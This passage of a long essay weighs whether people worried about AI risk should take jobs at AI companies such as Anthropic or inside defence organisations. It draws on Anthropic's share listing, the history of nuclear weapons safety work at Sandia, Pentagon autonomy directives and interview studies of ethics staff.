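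For example, suppose a company's AI agent damages a customer's files once in every 100 tasks, and the company limits it to 1,000 tasks a month. It causes about ten accidents. The safety team then reduces the rate to one in 1,000, and the company, reassured, allows 20,000 tasks. Each task is ten times safer, but the agent now causes about 20 accidents a month. (The numbers are invented.)

The usual reply is to judge each project individually, since the label "capabilities" is not very informative. One expert who argued this in *Anonymous advice* was most worried about work that makes it cheaper to train large models with a broad understanding of the world, and regarded that understanding as a main source of danger. Aligning an existing model adds little to its understanding but makes it more useful, and could give people better tools for the most dangerous period. The expert advised people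 to avoid work on the main obstacles to AGI unless it had a clear benefit for alignment or they took careful precautions, and to discuss borderline projects with others first.

This test is hard to apply to training like that in Zarkesh's first job, because such training can make a model much more capable without adding much to its understanding of the world. The test also cannot predict what managers will do with a safeguard. The agent's accidents doubled because the company changed how it used the agent. To prevent this, the safety team would have needed a say in the limit on tasks as well as a better safeguard.

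People also disagree about publication. Karnofsky thinks one benefit of a safety-minded company is that it can share what it learns. Two of the anonymous experts thought anyone advancing capabilities should do so privately, and one of them dismissed most claims that such work would help alignment as "paper-thin excuses". Carlsmith thinks parts of the AI safety community have been too fastidious about accelerating AI, though he sees arguments on both sides.

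### Lending the company a good name

Outsiders cannot inspect most of what an AI company does, so they judge it partly by the people who agree to work there. When a respected safety researcher joins, the public may trust the company more, whatever the researcher privately thinks of it. If the company does not deserve that trust, politicians may regulate it too lightly and other idealistic people may take jobs there too.

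Carlsmith accepts that his move to Anthropic sends a signal, and that part of it is accurate, since he feels better about working there than he would at some of its competitors. To keep people from reading more into it, he published his disagreements with the company before he started. He is substantially more worried about misalignment than he believes the typical person there is, and might push harder for regulation. He criticised Anthropic's former use of secret non-disparagement agreements, and noted evidence that some early investors had understood that it was committed to not pushing the frontier. He wrote that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, and that a wiser world would not let any of them try. He doesn't think he is obliged to defend Anthropic's conduct or to object publicly every time he disagrees.

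This is a good answer for people who read his essay, but it doesn't help an official or a job applicant who knows only that a well-known philosopher of AI risk works at Anthropic. Few employees will publish anything so frank, though most also have much less reputation to lend. For the engineer in the last section, the net benefit of taking the job was 4 chances in a million. If she were so famous that misplaced trust in her name would do more harm than that, she should decline the job.

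Misplaced trust could now cost investors money as well. In the preliminary prospectus for its shares, Anthropic calls developing advanced AI for humanity's benefit its "Company Purpose", a term that appears 42 times according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). It also warns that it may not achieve this purpose. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the disclosed risks include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors have therefore had a blunter warning than most people who hear that a respected researcher has joined the company.

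### Money and colleagues

People reason badly about conclusions that would make them lose their income, their friends or their good opinion of themselves. Staff at an AI company get all three from their work. According to this objection, honest employees will gradually come to underestimate the danger and will stay after they should have left.

One anonymous expert noticed that people at companies doing capabilities work tend to believe, or come to believe, that alignment will be fairly easy, and attributed this largely to motivated reasoning and conformity. Another imagined someone who joins OpenAI or DeepMind to learn, makes friends among the researchers, and ends up dismissing AI risk without ever hearing an argument that would have persuaded them at the start. Zarkesh says he did not see how much motivated reasoning he had been doing until he left.

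These are impressions, and recruitment may explain some of the pattern, since people who expect alignment to be easy have less reason to avoid the companies. Zarkesh's views may also have changed for social reasons after he left. He had hundreds of conversations with journalists, people in AI safety and staff at other companies, who could have influenced him as his colleagues once did.

Anthropic's stock market listing made the financial part of the argument much more concrete. The company sold 1.127 billion shares to the public at $83 each, and trading began on 19 November (Anthropic, 2026). About 5,300 employees reportedly hold shares worth a total of $232 billion (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). That averages about $44 million each, but early employees hold far more than recent ones.

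The listing makes it easier for early employees to leave. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic IPO set to make thousands of employees millionaires* (2026), holders of staff options had paper gains of $119 billion at the end of September. About $73 billion of that had vested, meaning that the holders had served long enough to own it outright, while the other $46 billion or so still depended on their staying. Sacra, a research firm, estimated that roughly 2,800 current and former employees held at least $1 million in vested shares before tax. If so, at least 2,500 of the current staff held less, and they have the most to lose by resigning soon.

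Even staff whose shares have vested cannot sell everything at once. They could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, and may sell up to 35% more after the results for the 2026 financial year. After that, most must set the number of shares, the price and the date of a sale in advance, and many must then wait 60 days, according to Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. The schedule in Financial Express's *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* continues past the company's results for the second quarter of 2027.

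An employee with 100,000 vested shares, worth $8.3 million at the offer price, could afford to leave after selling 10,000 on the first day. But if the company delayed a model and the share price fell by 10%, she would lose about $750,000 on her remaining 90,000 shares. If she had sold another 35,000 first, she would still lose more than $450,000. She can also check the price every day. Within a week of the listing, the share price had dipped below its level on the day of the offering, according to an Axios report in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026).

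Outside shareholders cannot vote for faster releases, because the founders keep control through a special class of shares. But the founders have the most money at stake. Forbes estimates each of the seven founders at about $20 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). They include Chris Olah, who leads research into the inner workings of models, and Daniela Amodei, the company's president and Karnofsky's wife. Mowshowitz also reads the filing as allowing founders and employees together to overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to protect the company's purpose. If that reading is right, the people with the most to lose from a costly safety decision could override the Trust.

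Financial incentives do not keep everyone at AI companies. Kim notes in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* that Coxon resigned before his options vested. On the day of Anthropic's listing, Palazzolo raised the possibility in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* that newly rich staff would leave, but it is too soon to know whether they will.

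Carlsmith plans to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares lose value. He points out that outsiders who own AI stocks face a similar temptation, though an insider's decisions about safety may affect the share price. He formed and published most of his views before joining, and intends to keep talking to people who disagree with the company. He would not promise to resist every change towards his colleagues' opinions, since some of those opinions might be right. One anonymous expert suggested spending some years inside the companies and some outside.

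Carlsmith also said he would leave if he concluded that taking the job had been a mistake, and that being unable to write enough in public would be a strong reason to go. He thought his most likely reason for leaving, though, would be that he could do better work elsewhere. These conditions all depend on his own judgement, which the job might distort. An observable condition would be safer, such as resigning if the company released a model against the advice of its own safety reviewers.

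### Losing a public voice

Politicians and the public need people who understand frontier AI and can speak freely about it. Employees of AI companies must keep secrets, consider the press office and work with colleagues they would rather not embarrass. When a company hires a good public critic, the public may therefore lose that person's criticism.

Carlsmith, who already wrote for the public, spent some time settling terms for his writing with Anthropic before he joined. He needs the company's approval to write about the subject he will know best, his own work there, which includes the document on Claude's behaviour. He can write freely on everything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He also agreed to keep the communications staff informally updated about what he plans to write on AI. He expected social pressure and lack of time to restrict him as well,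 and knew that readers might treat his opinions differently once he worked for an AI company.

Some employees do speak bluntly. After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote publicly that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance above 10% within a decade. This shows that staff can say alarming things about AI in general, as Anthropic does in its prospectus, but it is weaker evidence that they can criticise a particular decision by their employer. Coxon said many executives and senior researchers express fears in private that they soften for the press.

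The public then has to rely on anonymous accounts. In November, Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that many people at Anthropic think humanity should one day hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, denied that he had ever favoured giving up human control and accused Axios of confusing this with automating particular tasks. Readers could not question the sources and had little basis for deciding who was right.

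The silence may be temporary, and people who leave can bring useful knowledge with them. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* gives two examples from OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a policy researcher, later founded the AI Futures Project and co-wrote the influential report *AI 2027*. Jade Leung, who had led governance work, became chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute. However, 80,000 Hours warns elsewhere that governments and independent evaluators may hesitate to hire a candidate who still owns shares in an AI company.

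### Too many people in one firm

Few people have both the skill and the desire to do AI safety work, and a large share of them work at Anthropic. Critics think another such person would contribute more elsewhere. They also worry that people at one firm will come to think alike, that their friends outside will be reluctant to criticise the firm, and that too much will depend on one company's choices.

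Carlsmith agrees that this is a real concern, and counts it among the reasons to think Anthropic might do net harm. He accepts that he is making the concentration worse, but says that the work he wants to do on Claude's behaviour is notably better to do there, and that it helps to have colleagues with the same interests. His first reason is persuasive for someone with an unusual skill that one employer especially needs. But many capable engineers could do their work just as well at Google DeepMind, a government institute or a nonprofit, and Anthropic needs them less now that it has moved so many of its own researchers to safety.

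Coordination is also a problem. If 20 people each judge that Anthropic is slightly better for them than four other employers, all 20 will go to Anthropic. They might do more good with 12 at Anthropic and two at each of the others, but none of them can bring that about alone. To allow for this, anyone choosing between similar offers could give extra weight to the employer that other people worried about AI are turning down.

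### Objections to the company and objections to the job

The first objection rules out every role for someone who thinks it wrong to help a dangerous company in any way. For everyone else, the company's overall effect is only one consideration. Even if Zarkesh is right about Anthropic's effect on the race, protecting its models from theft could still reduce risk.

The concerns about reputation and concentrated talent also depend on the employer, so moving to another team inside Anthropic would hardly change them. Taking a similar job at a company with fewer safety staff would make talent less concentrated, but might lend the researcher's reputation to a less careful company.

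The effect on capabilities varies from job to job. One of the anonymous experts advised looking at the team as well as the organisation, because some heavily criticised companies have teams that care about alignment, and some companies known for safety have large teams working to accelerate AI. Another expert supported taking a capabilities job in order to lobby for safety, but only if the post was very senior.

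An applicant can negotiate some of the rest, as Carlsmith did over his writing. She can ask for written terms on what she may publish, find out when her shares vest and when she could sell them, and ask who decides how the company will use her work. If she gets no good answer about who decides, a job title with "safety" in it should not reassure her.

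## Working inside a defence organisation

An engineer who joins a defence organisation can usually find out who will decide how her work is used, because commanders and senior civilians have written authority over such decisions. Unlike AI companies, militaries also choose which weapons to request, test them before use, and issue rules that their members must obey. A single sentence she gets into such a rule can affect every later programme the rule covers.

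An advocate can also present safety as part of reliability. Commanders accept this argument, and an advocate can make it without asking officers to doubt the weapon's purpose. A weapon that fires at the wrong moment can kill its own crew, and one that fails under stress can lose a battle. Designers of nuclear weapons use the term "always/never" for the requirement that a weapon always work when the president orders its use and never detonate otherwise.

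The first argument against working inside a defence organisation is secrecy. Most evidence about faults in weapons is classified, so employees cannot show it to outsiders who might help. They have to raise objections through superiors who may be responsible for the programme they are criticising. Officers and political appointees change posts every few years, so an ally may leave before making a decision. Fear of a rival power makes any delay look dangerous. Rules are also as easy for new leaders to cancel as they were to make.

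Nuclear weapons are a good test of these claims because the record covers several decades. Much of that record comes from *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001). William Stevens worked on nuclear weapons safety for about three decades, mostly at Sandia, which designs the weapons' non-nuclear parts, and he took part in many of the disputes he describes. Sandia worked for the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, and later for its successors, so Sandia's engineers were inside the weapons programme but outside the military chain of command.

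### From a RAND study to locks on weapons

RAND, a think tank that worked for the Air Force, produced an early argument for locks. *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (Iklé, 1958) proposed locks on the weapons themselves and wider use of sensors that would keep a warhead from firing outside a real attack. The blog Isegoria reposted a recollection, apparently Iklé's own, that a single airman might sometimes have had access to a weapon and could have set it off alone.

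Iklé joined a discussion that had already begun. Sandia was developing sensors of this kind in 1958. One was a switch that closed only when it detected a missile's change of speed in flight, so that a warhead dropped from a lorry would stay inert. In May 1959 Sandia made Stevens coordinator of a multimillion-dollar programme to put such devices in every warhead bound for Europe. To his astonishment, his own colleagues were the first to resist. The groups designing the weapons resented a safety device that management had forced on them, and some did not want to explain to officers why it was necessary. Sandia staff called the devices "goof-proofers", which offended the Air Force.

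The lock grew out of a switch that Don Wilkes, a Sandia engineer, had invented for a different problem. The switch closed only when it received a particular series of electrical pulses from outside the weapon. One use for it was in demolition charges, which soldiers carry into place, so there is no flight for a sensor to detect. In 1960 Leon Smith and Don Cotter of Sandia described the switch to Harold Agnew, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory. That December Agnew toured with members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, who were worried about who really controlled the American weapons in NATO countries. He realised that the switch could make a weapon useless to anyone without the code.

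The Joint Chiefs of Staff replied that no single device could make weapons both safer and more ready for use, and that those in Europe were safe enough. Three high-level groups studied the question in 1961, and some of their members thought guarding the weapons would be enough. On 6 June 1962, President Kennedy ordered locks for all American nuclear weapons that supported NATO. The laboratories received an extra $23 million for the work. The armed services got the device's name softened from "Prescribed Action Link" to "Permissive Action Link".

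Less than four years passed between Iklé's memorandum and Kennedy's order. Iklé had made the case early, but there is no direct evidence that his memorandum caused the decision. A working switch, and a congressional committee willing to press for it, did more than the memorandum to speed the order.

Officers had some reason to doubt the first locks, because the batteries and chargers soon became unreliable. Sandia sent two engineers, Ken Flynn and Gene Ives, to work alongside the crews in Europe. They solved problems on the spot, sent back suggested design changes and, according to Stevens, calmed some of the extreme resentment. Kennedy's order did not cover the Strategic Air Command's bombers. The journalist Eric Schlosser writes in his history *Command and Control* that the command resisted locks on its bombs for almost twenty years.

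### The right to disagree in writing

In 1960 the Pentagon issued a directive on safety studies of nuclear weapon systems. Unusually, it required every member of a study group to sign the group's report, and the report had to include any minority views. Stevens counts about 50 minority opinions in the first fifteen years. The group's only civilian voting member submitted more than 90% of them, and at least one military member joined in about 30% of cases. Officers in these groups rarely dissented unless the civilian did. Sandia's staff had no vote, so they had to persuade a voting member to adopt their objection. The majority accepted some objections that began this way, so the count doesn't include them.

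One dissenter forced the Navy to alter its submarines. In 1970 a review of the Polaris A3 missile raised the possibility that a knowledgeable crew member could tamper with the metal shields around the launch circuits and launch a missile. The Navy offered some immediate measures, and two members of the review group who had shared the concern dropped it, but Richard Shay, the Atomic Energy Commission's member, persisted. With help from Sandia's metallurgists, he showed how easily someone could get through the shield. He then briefed Carl Walske, the Pentagon's senior official for atomic energy, and the Navy had to make changes costing millions of dollars. In 1974 Shay received a merit pay rise for this and other safety work.

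Walske had given such objectors limits they could cite. In 1968, after a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed at Thule in Greenland, he set limits on the probability that a fault in a warhead would cause a nuclear explosion. The limit was one in a billion over the warhead's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million in an accident such as a fire or a crash.

The limits mattered in a dispute over Safeguard, a system of nuclear-armed missiles for shooting down incoming warheads. In May 1972 an Army safety committee unanimously found that the Army's part of the design would not reliably prevent a nuclear explosion in an accident. The finding threatened the prominent programme's schedule, and the project office appealed to Walske. When its briefer showed a slide with a limit looser than one in a million, Walske demanded to know how his standard had come to be relaxed, then asked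 whether the Army could meet even the looser one. Nobody answered, so Stevens said that the Army's estimate might hold in normal conditions, but that nobody could predict what the hardware would do in an accident.

Walske ordered a special assessment. Jack Hickman of Sandia found that one electrical fault could defeat a safety switch and set off the launch circuits of the Sprint missile. The Army corrected some faults before deployment. For those it had no time to correct, new rules forbade crews to connect the warhead until they were about to lower the missile into its silo. Stevens's account favours him, but the changes it describes to the missile and the rules are specific. It also helped him that the missile was still in development, that the remedies did not require cancelling it, and that the official hearing the appeal had written the standard.

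### Sixteen years of argument over older weapons

Weapons already in service were much harder to change. In January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell from it. The physicist Sidney Drell later wrote that a single switch had prevented a full nuclear explosion. After the Thule crash, Sandia set up a nuclear safety department under Stevens, and his colleague Stan Spray began burning and crushing weapon parts to test them. Spray's group found that a charred circuit board could conduct electricity, so a fire could create a path for current around an open switch.

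By 1972 Sandia had a design that dealt with this problem. Suppose a bomb is inside a burning aircraft. A barrier called a strong link keeps electricity away from the detonators until it receives a signal with a pattern that a fire or short circuit is extremely unlikely to produce. Another part, called a weak link, is needed for detonation but fails early in the heat. The fire therefore disables the bomb before it can destroy the barrier.

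Bob Peurifoy, who became Sandia's director of weapon development in September 1973, was the design's main champion. According to Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Tribute to Robert L. Peurifoy*, he worked at Sandia for 39 years and retired as a vice president. He required the design in all new weapons, and Schlosser reports that Peurifoy refused to sign the release of any weapon without it. No weapon could enter the stockpile without that signature. Peurifoy dated the first bomb with the design to 1976, while Sandia National Laboratories gives 1977 and adds that it has applied the improvements to every design since. The change therefore took about five years where Peurifoy could withhold his approval.

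Even so, the Air Force could partly undo it. The first bomb with the new design, a version of the B61, went to F-4 aircraft in Europe that could not send the special signal in flight. Stevens wanted the loading crews to send the signal from the ground, as late as possible. Instead, the Air Force had them bypass the device when they loaded the bomb, so the aircraft stood on alert without one of the bomb's two protections against accidental detonation.

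Peurifoy had no authority over bombs the military already held. In February 1974 he and his superior, Glenn Fowler, asked Sandia's top managers to support refitting them. Some managers were indifferent. Others objected that a refit would suggest that Sandia's earlier work had been imperfect, that newer weapons would replace the old ones anyway, and that the money would be better spent on research. In April the two men appealed to Major General Ernest Graves, who oversaw weapons work at the Atomic Energy Commission, but he did nothing.

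On 15 November 1974, Fowler put the concerns in a letter to Graves. He recommended retiring or refitting seven types of weapon and replacing four more. Until then, he wanted the secretary of defense to know the risk and the weapons to be kept on alert only for missions that national security absolutely required.

Don Cotter, an old colleague who had promoted sensors and locks at Sandia, was by this time the Pentagon's senior official for atomic energy. When he and Graves visited the laboratory and saw Spray's burned circuit boards, they reportedly reacted so angrily "that their comments defied reason", as Stevens puts it. Cotter's committee still approved a joint study of the whole stockpile in May 1975. Stevens admired the study's technical work, but regarded most of the official response to the letter as delay.

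The Pentagon was reluctant partly because a refit would cost about $100,000 per weapon, by Peurifoy's estimate, and there were thousands of weapons. In 1979 officials agreed to schedule some of the work, as long as it took no money from new weapons. Engineers began to refit the Mark 28, a common Air Force bomb, in 1984, but the money ran out a year later. The Air Force also argued that it had improved its fire precautions and would soon retire the old weapons. Major accidents had become rare after 1968, which gave its argument some support. But in September 1980 a B-52 loaded with nuclear weapons caught fire at Grand Forks, North Dakota, and the wind happened to blow the flames away from the weapons.

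Peurifoy's group kept explaining the problem and had briefed some 5,000 people by 1990, according to Stevens. By then the remaining dispute was mostly about the SRAM-A, a short-range missile that bombers carried on alert.

In February 1988 Peurifoy wrote to Troy Wade, the acting head of defence programmes at the Department of Energy, asking him to arrange for the Nuclear Weapons Council, which coordinates the defence and energy departments, to visit Sandia and hear about the problem. He received no reply. That year a panel under Gordon Moe, a consultant and former White House adviser, concluded that attention to safety had declined. Sandia's president then signed a letter of concern, but only after softening it and redirecting it to a lower official to preserve good relations. He received no reply either. In March 1989 Peurifoy had Sandia's own lawyers examine whether the laboratory had done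 enough to make its concerns known, and they found that it had. The missiles were still on alert, although Sandia had met its formal obligations for fifteen years.

Then, by chance, Senator John Glenn visited Sandia on 26 April 1989 while he was in New Mexico to campaign for a colleague, and he heard Peurifoy's briefing. He promised to raise the matter with James Watkins, the secretary of energy. Moe prepared to brief Watkins and insisted that Peurifoy come too. Sandia's managers at first refused to pay for the trip and wanted Peurifoy at a staff meeting that day, but they relented. A year later the directors of the weapons laboratories voiced concern about the missile when Congress questioned them. On 25 May 1990 the *Washington Post* revealed that the Pentagon had decided to keep it on alert. In June the secretary of defense, Dick Cheney, took the missiles off alert while experts studied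 them, and in December, sixteen years after Fowler's letter, he made the change permanent.

Stevens attributes the success to commitment, perseverance, knowledge of how the system really worked, luck and a leak to the press. Moe also credited timing, because a refit in the 1970s would have covered far more weapons at much greater expense, while by 1990 the military was already planning to withdraw those that remained. The engineers' persistence still mattered, because their evidence was ready when Glenn arrived. In September 1980 a missile blew up in its silo at Damascus, Arkansas, and threw its warhead clear, but no American weapon caused an accidental nuclear explosion in those years, so nobody can say how much danger the engineers' work removed.

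Secrecy hampered them throughout. Peurifoy said he had not known about many accidents because he had no access to the reports. Stevens wrote his history for official use only, and the public can read it because the National Security Archive, a research group, requested it under the Freedom of Information Act. Peurifoy followed the secrecy rules and later told Schlosser that he regretted not having been braver. He reportedly received a poor performance rating in 1989, the year of Glenn's visit.

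### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's closest AI equivalent to Walske's limits is Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger working in the Pentagon's policy office, led the group that drafted it. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it on 21 November 2012. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force."

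The word "appropriate" lets officials adapt the rule to very different weapons, but it also makes the rule harder to enforce than Walske's. Stevens could argue that the Army had no evidence for its estimate, whereas an official who thinks a drone leaves too little to human judgement has no number to cite. The directive's main constraint is its requirement of senior review.

Many weapons do not need that review. DefenseScoop's list of exemptions includes operator-supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, and systems that use non-lethal force against equipment. CSIS, a Washington think tank, also lists cyber weapons in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. It notes that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop", a phrase that does not appear in the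 department's policy. Officials can grant the waivers, which Human Rights Watch criticised, for reasons that include "urgent military need".

In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said that no weapon had been required to go through the senior review. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, found no evidence that this had since changed. The prospect of a difficult review may have discouraged people from proposing the most worrying weapons. Or the military may have wanted few weapons that the directive covered, or been able to use an exemption for those it did want. Any of these could explain the absence of reviews, so that absence doesn't show how much the directive restrained anyone.

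The essay also reports that many people inside and outside the department believed the directive banned certain weapons. If managers avoided some projects because of this belief, part of the directive's effect came from a misunderstanding.

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who had studied autonomous weapons before he joined the Pentagon, was responsible for revising the directive. The new version took effect on 25 January 2023. Horowitz called the changes relatively minor and attributed the timing to bureaucratic deadlines, since the Department of Defense must renew, revise or cancel its directives every ten years. According to Breaking Defense, he also said that the directive prohibits no particular weapon and does not cover science and technology work. The directive will therefore be of little help to an engineer who objects to an early research project.

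The revision added a flowchart and a working group to handle reviews. Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that this had turned a vague process into one people could follow. Advocates who want autonomous weapons to be safe should welcome that, because managers are more likely to submit to a review they understand. But the change may be a setback for advocates who want no such weapons, since the new procedure also shows developers how to get approval.

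The directive is an internal policy, so the department's leaders can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. In the defence authorisation act for 2024, Congress required the department to report any change within 30 days. This gives opponents some notice of a change but no power to stop it.

### Ethical principles and new leaders

The Pentagon's AI principles also began with advisers. In October 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, a group of outside experts, proposed that the department's AI be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" is the closest to worries about loss of control, because it means people should be able to detect unintended behaviour and disengage or switch off a system that shows it. Secretary of Defense Mark Esper adopted the principles in February 2020.

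The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the Pentagon had founded in 2018, led the work of applying the principles. In 2022 the department merged it into a new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and published a plan for implementing them. The Potomac Officers Club's *DOD Updates Autonomous Weapon Systems Directive for Responsible AI Use* reported that the revised directive on weapons then required developers to comply with the principles and the plan. A board's advice had become a condition for building a weapon in about three years, and few internal advocates at AI companies could point to a comparable result.

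In May 2025 the new administration's secretary of defense, Pete Hegseth, ordered that the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation be cut to about half its size, leaving 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. Congress had created the office in 1983 to judge independently whether weapons work in realistic conditions, and it reports to Congress as well as to the secretary. Hegseth said that it duplicated other work and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, objected that they would damage oversight. The law that created the office remained in force, but the remaining staff could examine fewer systems, or the same number less thoroughly.

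In August 2025 the Pentagon moved its AI office down a level, so that it reported to the official in charge of research and engineering instead of directly to the deputy secretary.

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 set different priorities. He wanted an "AI-first" force and wrote that the risk of moving too slowly was greater than the risk of imperfect alignment. He told officials to make the newest commercial models available within 30 days of release. He also set up a board that could waive requirements not fixed by law, and named testing and certification among the possible obstacles. Under the heading of responsible AI, he rejected models with ideological "tuning" and directed the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, a demand central to its dispute with Anthropic.

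Hegseth argues that an enemy with better AI would endanger American soldiers, and that slow approval has often denied them useful technology. An internal advocate can accept both points and still ask for tests, because soldiers also need to know when a model will fail. But she now has to make that case to leaders who have stated in writing that speed comes first, and she has a smaller testing office to support her. Her position is weaker even though the principles have not been repealed.

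### Advisers at the British defence ministry

Britain's Ministry of Defence set up an AI Ethics Advisory Panel in 2021, with members from universities, industry and civil society as well as the ministry, and described it in 2022 when it published its ethical principles for AI. The members could comment on policy but could not approve or block a weapon. Critics of military AI could therefore put their views to senior officials without joining the ministry.

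In December 2023 the House of Lords committee report *Proceed with Caution* recommended a wider role for the panel, including scrutiny of how the armed forces applied the principles, and more openness about its work. Both recommendations concern the weakness of a purely advisory body, since outsiders cannot easily tell whether the ministry has followed its advice.

The ministry went further in November 2024, when it published internal rules titled *Dependable AI in Defence*. These require its organisations to name senior officers responsible for the ethical use of AI. A named officer is easier to hold to account than a panel, although officers leave their posts and a minister can still change the rules.

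### What the nuclear engineers had

Spray could show a general a burned circuit board as physical evidence, and anyone who doubted it could burn another. The engineers could not directly measure a probability of one in a billion. Weaver, a systems engineer at Sandia, explains that the laboratory supports claims about probabilities that low by designing in passive safety features, with no underground weapon tests and only limited testing of other kinds. The argument rests on physical facts, such as the temperature at which a part fails.

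AI testers can also count faults, such as how often a model mistakes a bus for a missile launcher. But this rate may change with the weather, the country or an enemy's attempt at deception. Engineers also do not yet know how to give a model a weak link that reliably disables it before it does something dangerous. An official who wants to field the system can reply that the next version will be better, and may well be right about the average error rate.

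The nuclear engineers also stayed in their jobs long enough to outlast their opponents. Stevens contrasts the short postings and high turnover in the military and the Pentagon with the long careers in the civilian weapons agencies. Peurifoy was at Sandia before the Fowler letter and still there when Cheney acted on the last missiles. AI specialists in government can often earn far more at a company, and political appointees usually leave with the administration that chose them. Even if they stayed, a sixteen-year campaign would be far too slow for AI, because the military could replace its models many times before the campaign ended. Frequent replacement does give advocates more chances to ask for better safeguards, and Peurifoy succeeded soonest with new weapons.

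The greatest difference is that an adviser on AI ethics normally lacks the authority Peurifoy and Shay had. Peurifoy could refuse to sign, and Shay had a right to put his dissent in a report that senior officials would read. Someone who wants to improve safety from inside a military would therefore do better to seek a post in testing, certification or legal review than a purely advisory one, even if the adviser's title sounds more relevant.

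Sandia designed the weapons' safety devices and worked for a civilian agency with its own legal responsibility for them. The most capable AI models, by contrast, come from private companies, so the people who understand them best, and whose position is most like Peurifoy's, are often company employees. Their influence over military use depends on what their employer puts in its contract with the Pentagon and whether it is willing to lose the business.

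## How internal advocates gain influence and why they often lack it

People who work on ethics or safety in technology companies rarely have anything like Bob Peurifoy's power to refuse a signature. They usually have to persuade colleagues who are free to ignore them, and three interview studies describe how they try and why they often fail.

### The interview studies

Rakova and colleagues held 26 interviews at 19 organisations in late 2019. Eleven of the participants did this work as volunteers on top of their official jobs, and 14 were not part of a team. Some had left their employers by the following October.

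*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, and many of the others declined because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. Four of the 25 worked on machine learning without an ethics role, which gave the researchers a limited view from outside ethics work. One of the study's authors worked at Google.

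For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people at eight companies between February and July 2023. They asked separately whether ethics staff could get a new practice adopted, such as a review before release, and whether it then changed any products. Participants could describe many practices they had introduced, but often knew little about what product teams had decided as a result.

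All three samples are small, and the researchers found participants largely through contacts, social media and referrals. They relied on participants' own accounts, which nobody else can check because the participants are anonymous. Frustrated employees may have been more eager to talk, while those with the strictest confidentiality agreements probably stayed silent. Most participants worked on matters such as fairness and misinformation, and the last interviews took place two months before Anthropic published its first safety framework. Frontier AI companies have since grown much larger and adopted formal procedures like OpenAI's. The studies are therefore better evidence of how influence works than of how much influence safety staff have today.

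Conditions seem to have improved. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. The early ones mostly described individuals improvising. Since 2023, researchers have more often found specialist jobs, standard tests and compulsory checks, though staff still complain of uneven support. In one of the studies, 26 practitioners interviewed in both 2020 and 2023 thought the industry had come to take AI ethics more seriously. But 106 of the studies used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so there is much more evidence about what staff believe than about whether products became safer. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research.

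Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, studied work closer to that of frontier safety teams. They interviewed 17 people in China involved in red teaming, which means attacking an AI system to find its faults. They too concluded that organisational resistance and inertia made the work less effective. However, only six participants worked on AI risks inside technology companies, and more than half had under a year's experience of red teaming.

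### How a finding comes to nothing

A company can decouple its policy from its conduct in two ways. It may promise a review and not hold it, or it may hold the review and launch the product whatever the reviewers find. Outsiders will have trouble detecting the second, because the company can truthfully say that the review took place. One scientist told Ahlawat and colleagues about joining the preparations for a major launch, three months before the date, at a company with well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures. The instructions included "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think."

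In *Technology Ethics in Action*, Green (2021) argues that such work enables "ethics-washing", in which companies use the language of ethics to defuse criticism and resist regulation. Ali and colleagues think this explanation is too simple, because their interviewees won some changes and found most colleagues agreeable.

Decoupling can also arise without any plan to deceive. A company under public pressure publishes principles and hires a team to apply them. It doesn't give the team a product, a budget for repairs or authority over launches, because product managers already control those. The team then has to look for products to examine and ask busy people for help.

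The influence of ethics staff now depends on personal persuasion. One interviewee told Ali and colleagues that she needed engineers' help but could not message them too often. Another found out which member of a product team the others listened to, and made sure that person was there when he presented his results. Ethics staff worked most with teams that welcomed them and sometimes gave up on those that did not, so the least careful teams could receive the least scrutiny.

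Some managers barely knew that ethics staff existed. A director at a large company said he had never needed to consult its fairness team, and that ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. Academics had repeatedly criticised that company for racial bias in its algorithms. Ali and colleagues also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their own company. Other managers knew that such teams existed and relied on them too much. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) describes some product managers working with generative AI who took no action because they assumed that another team had already dealt with the problem.

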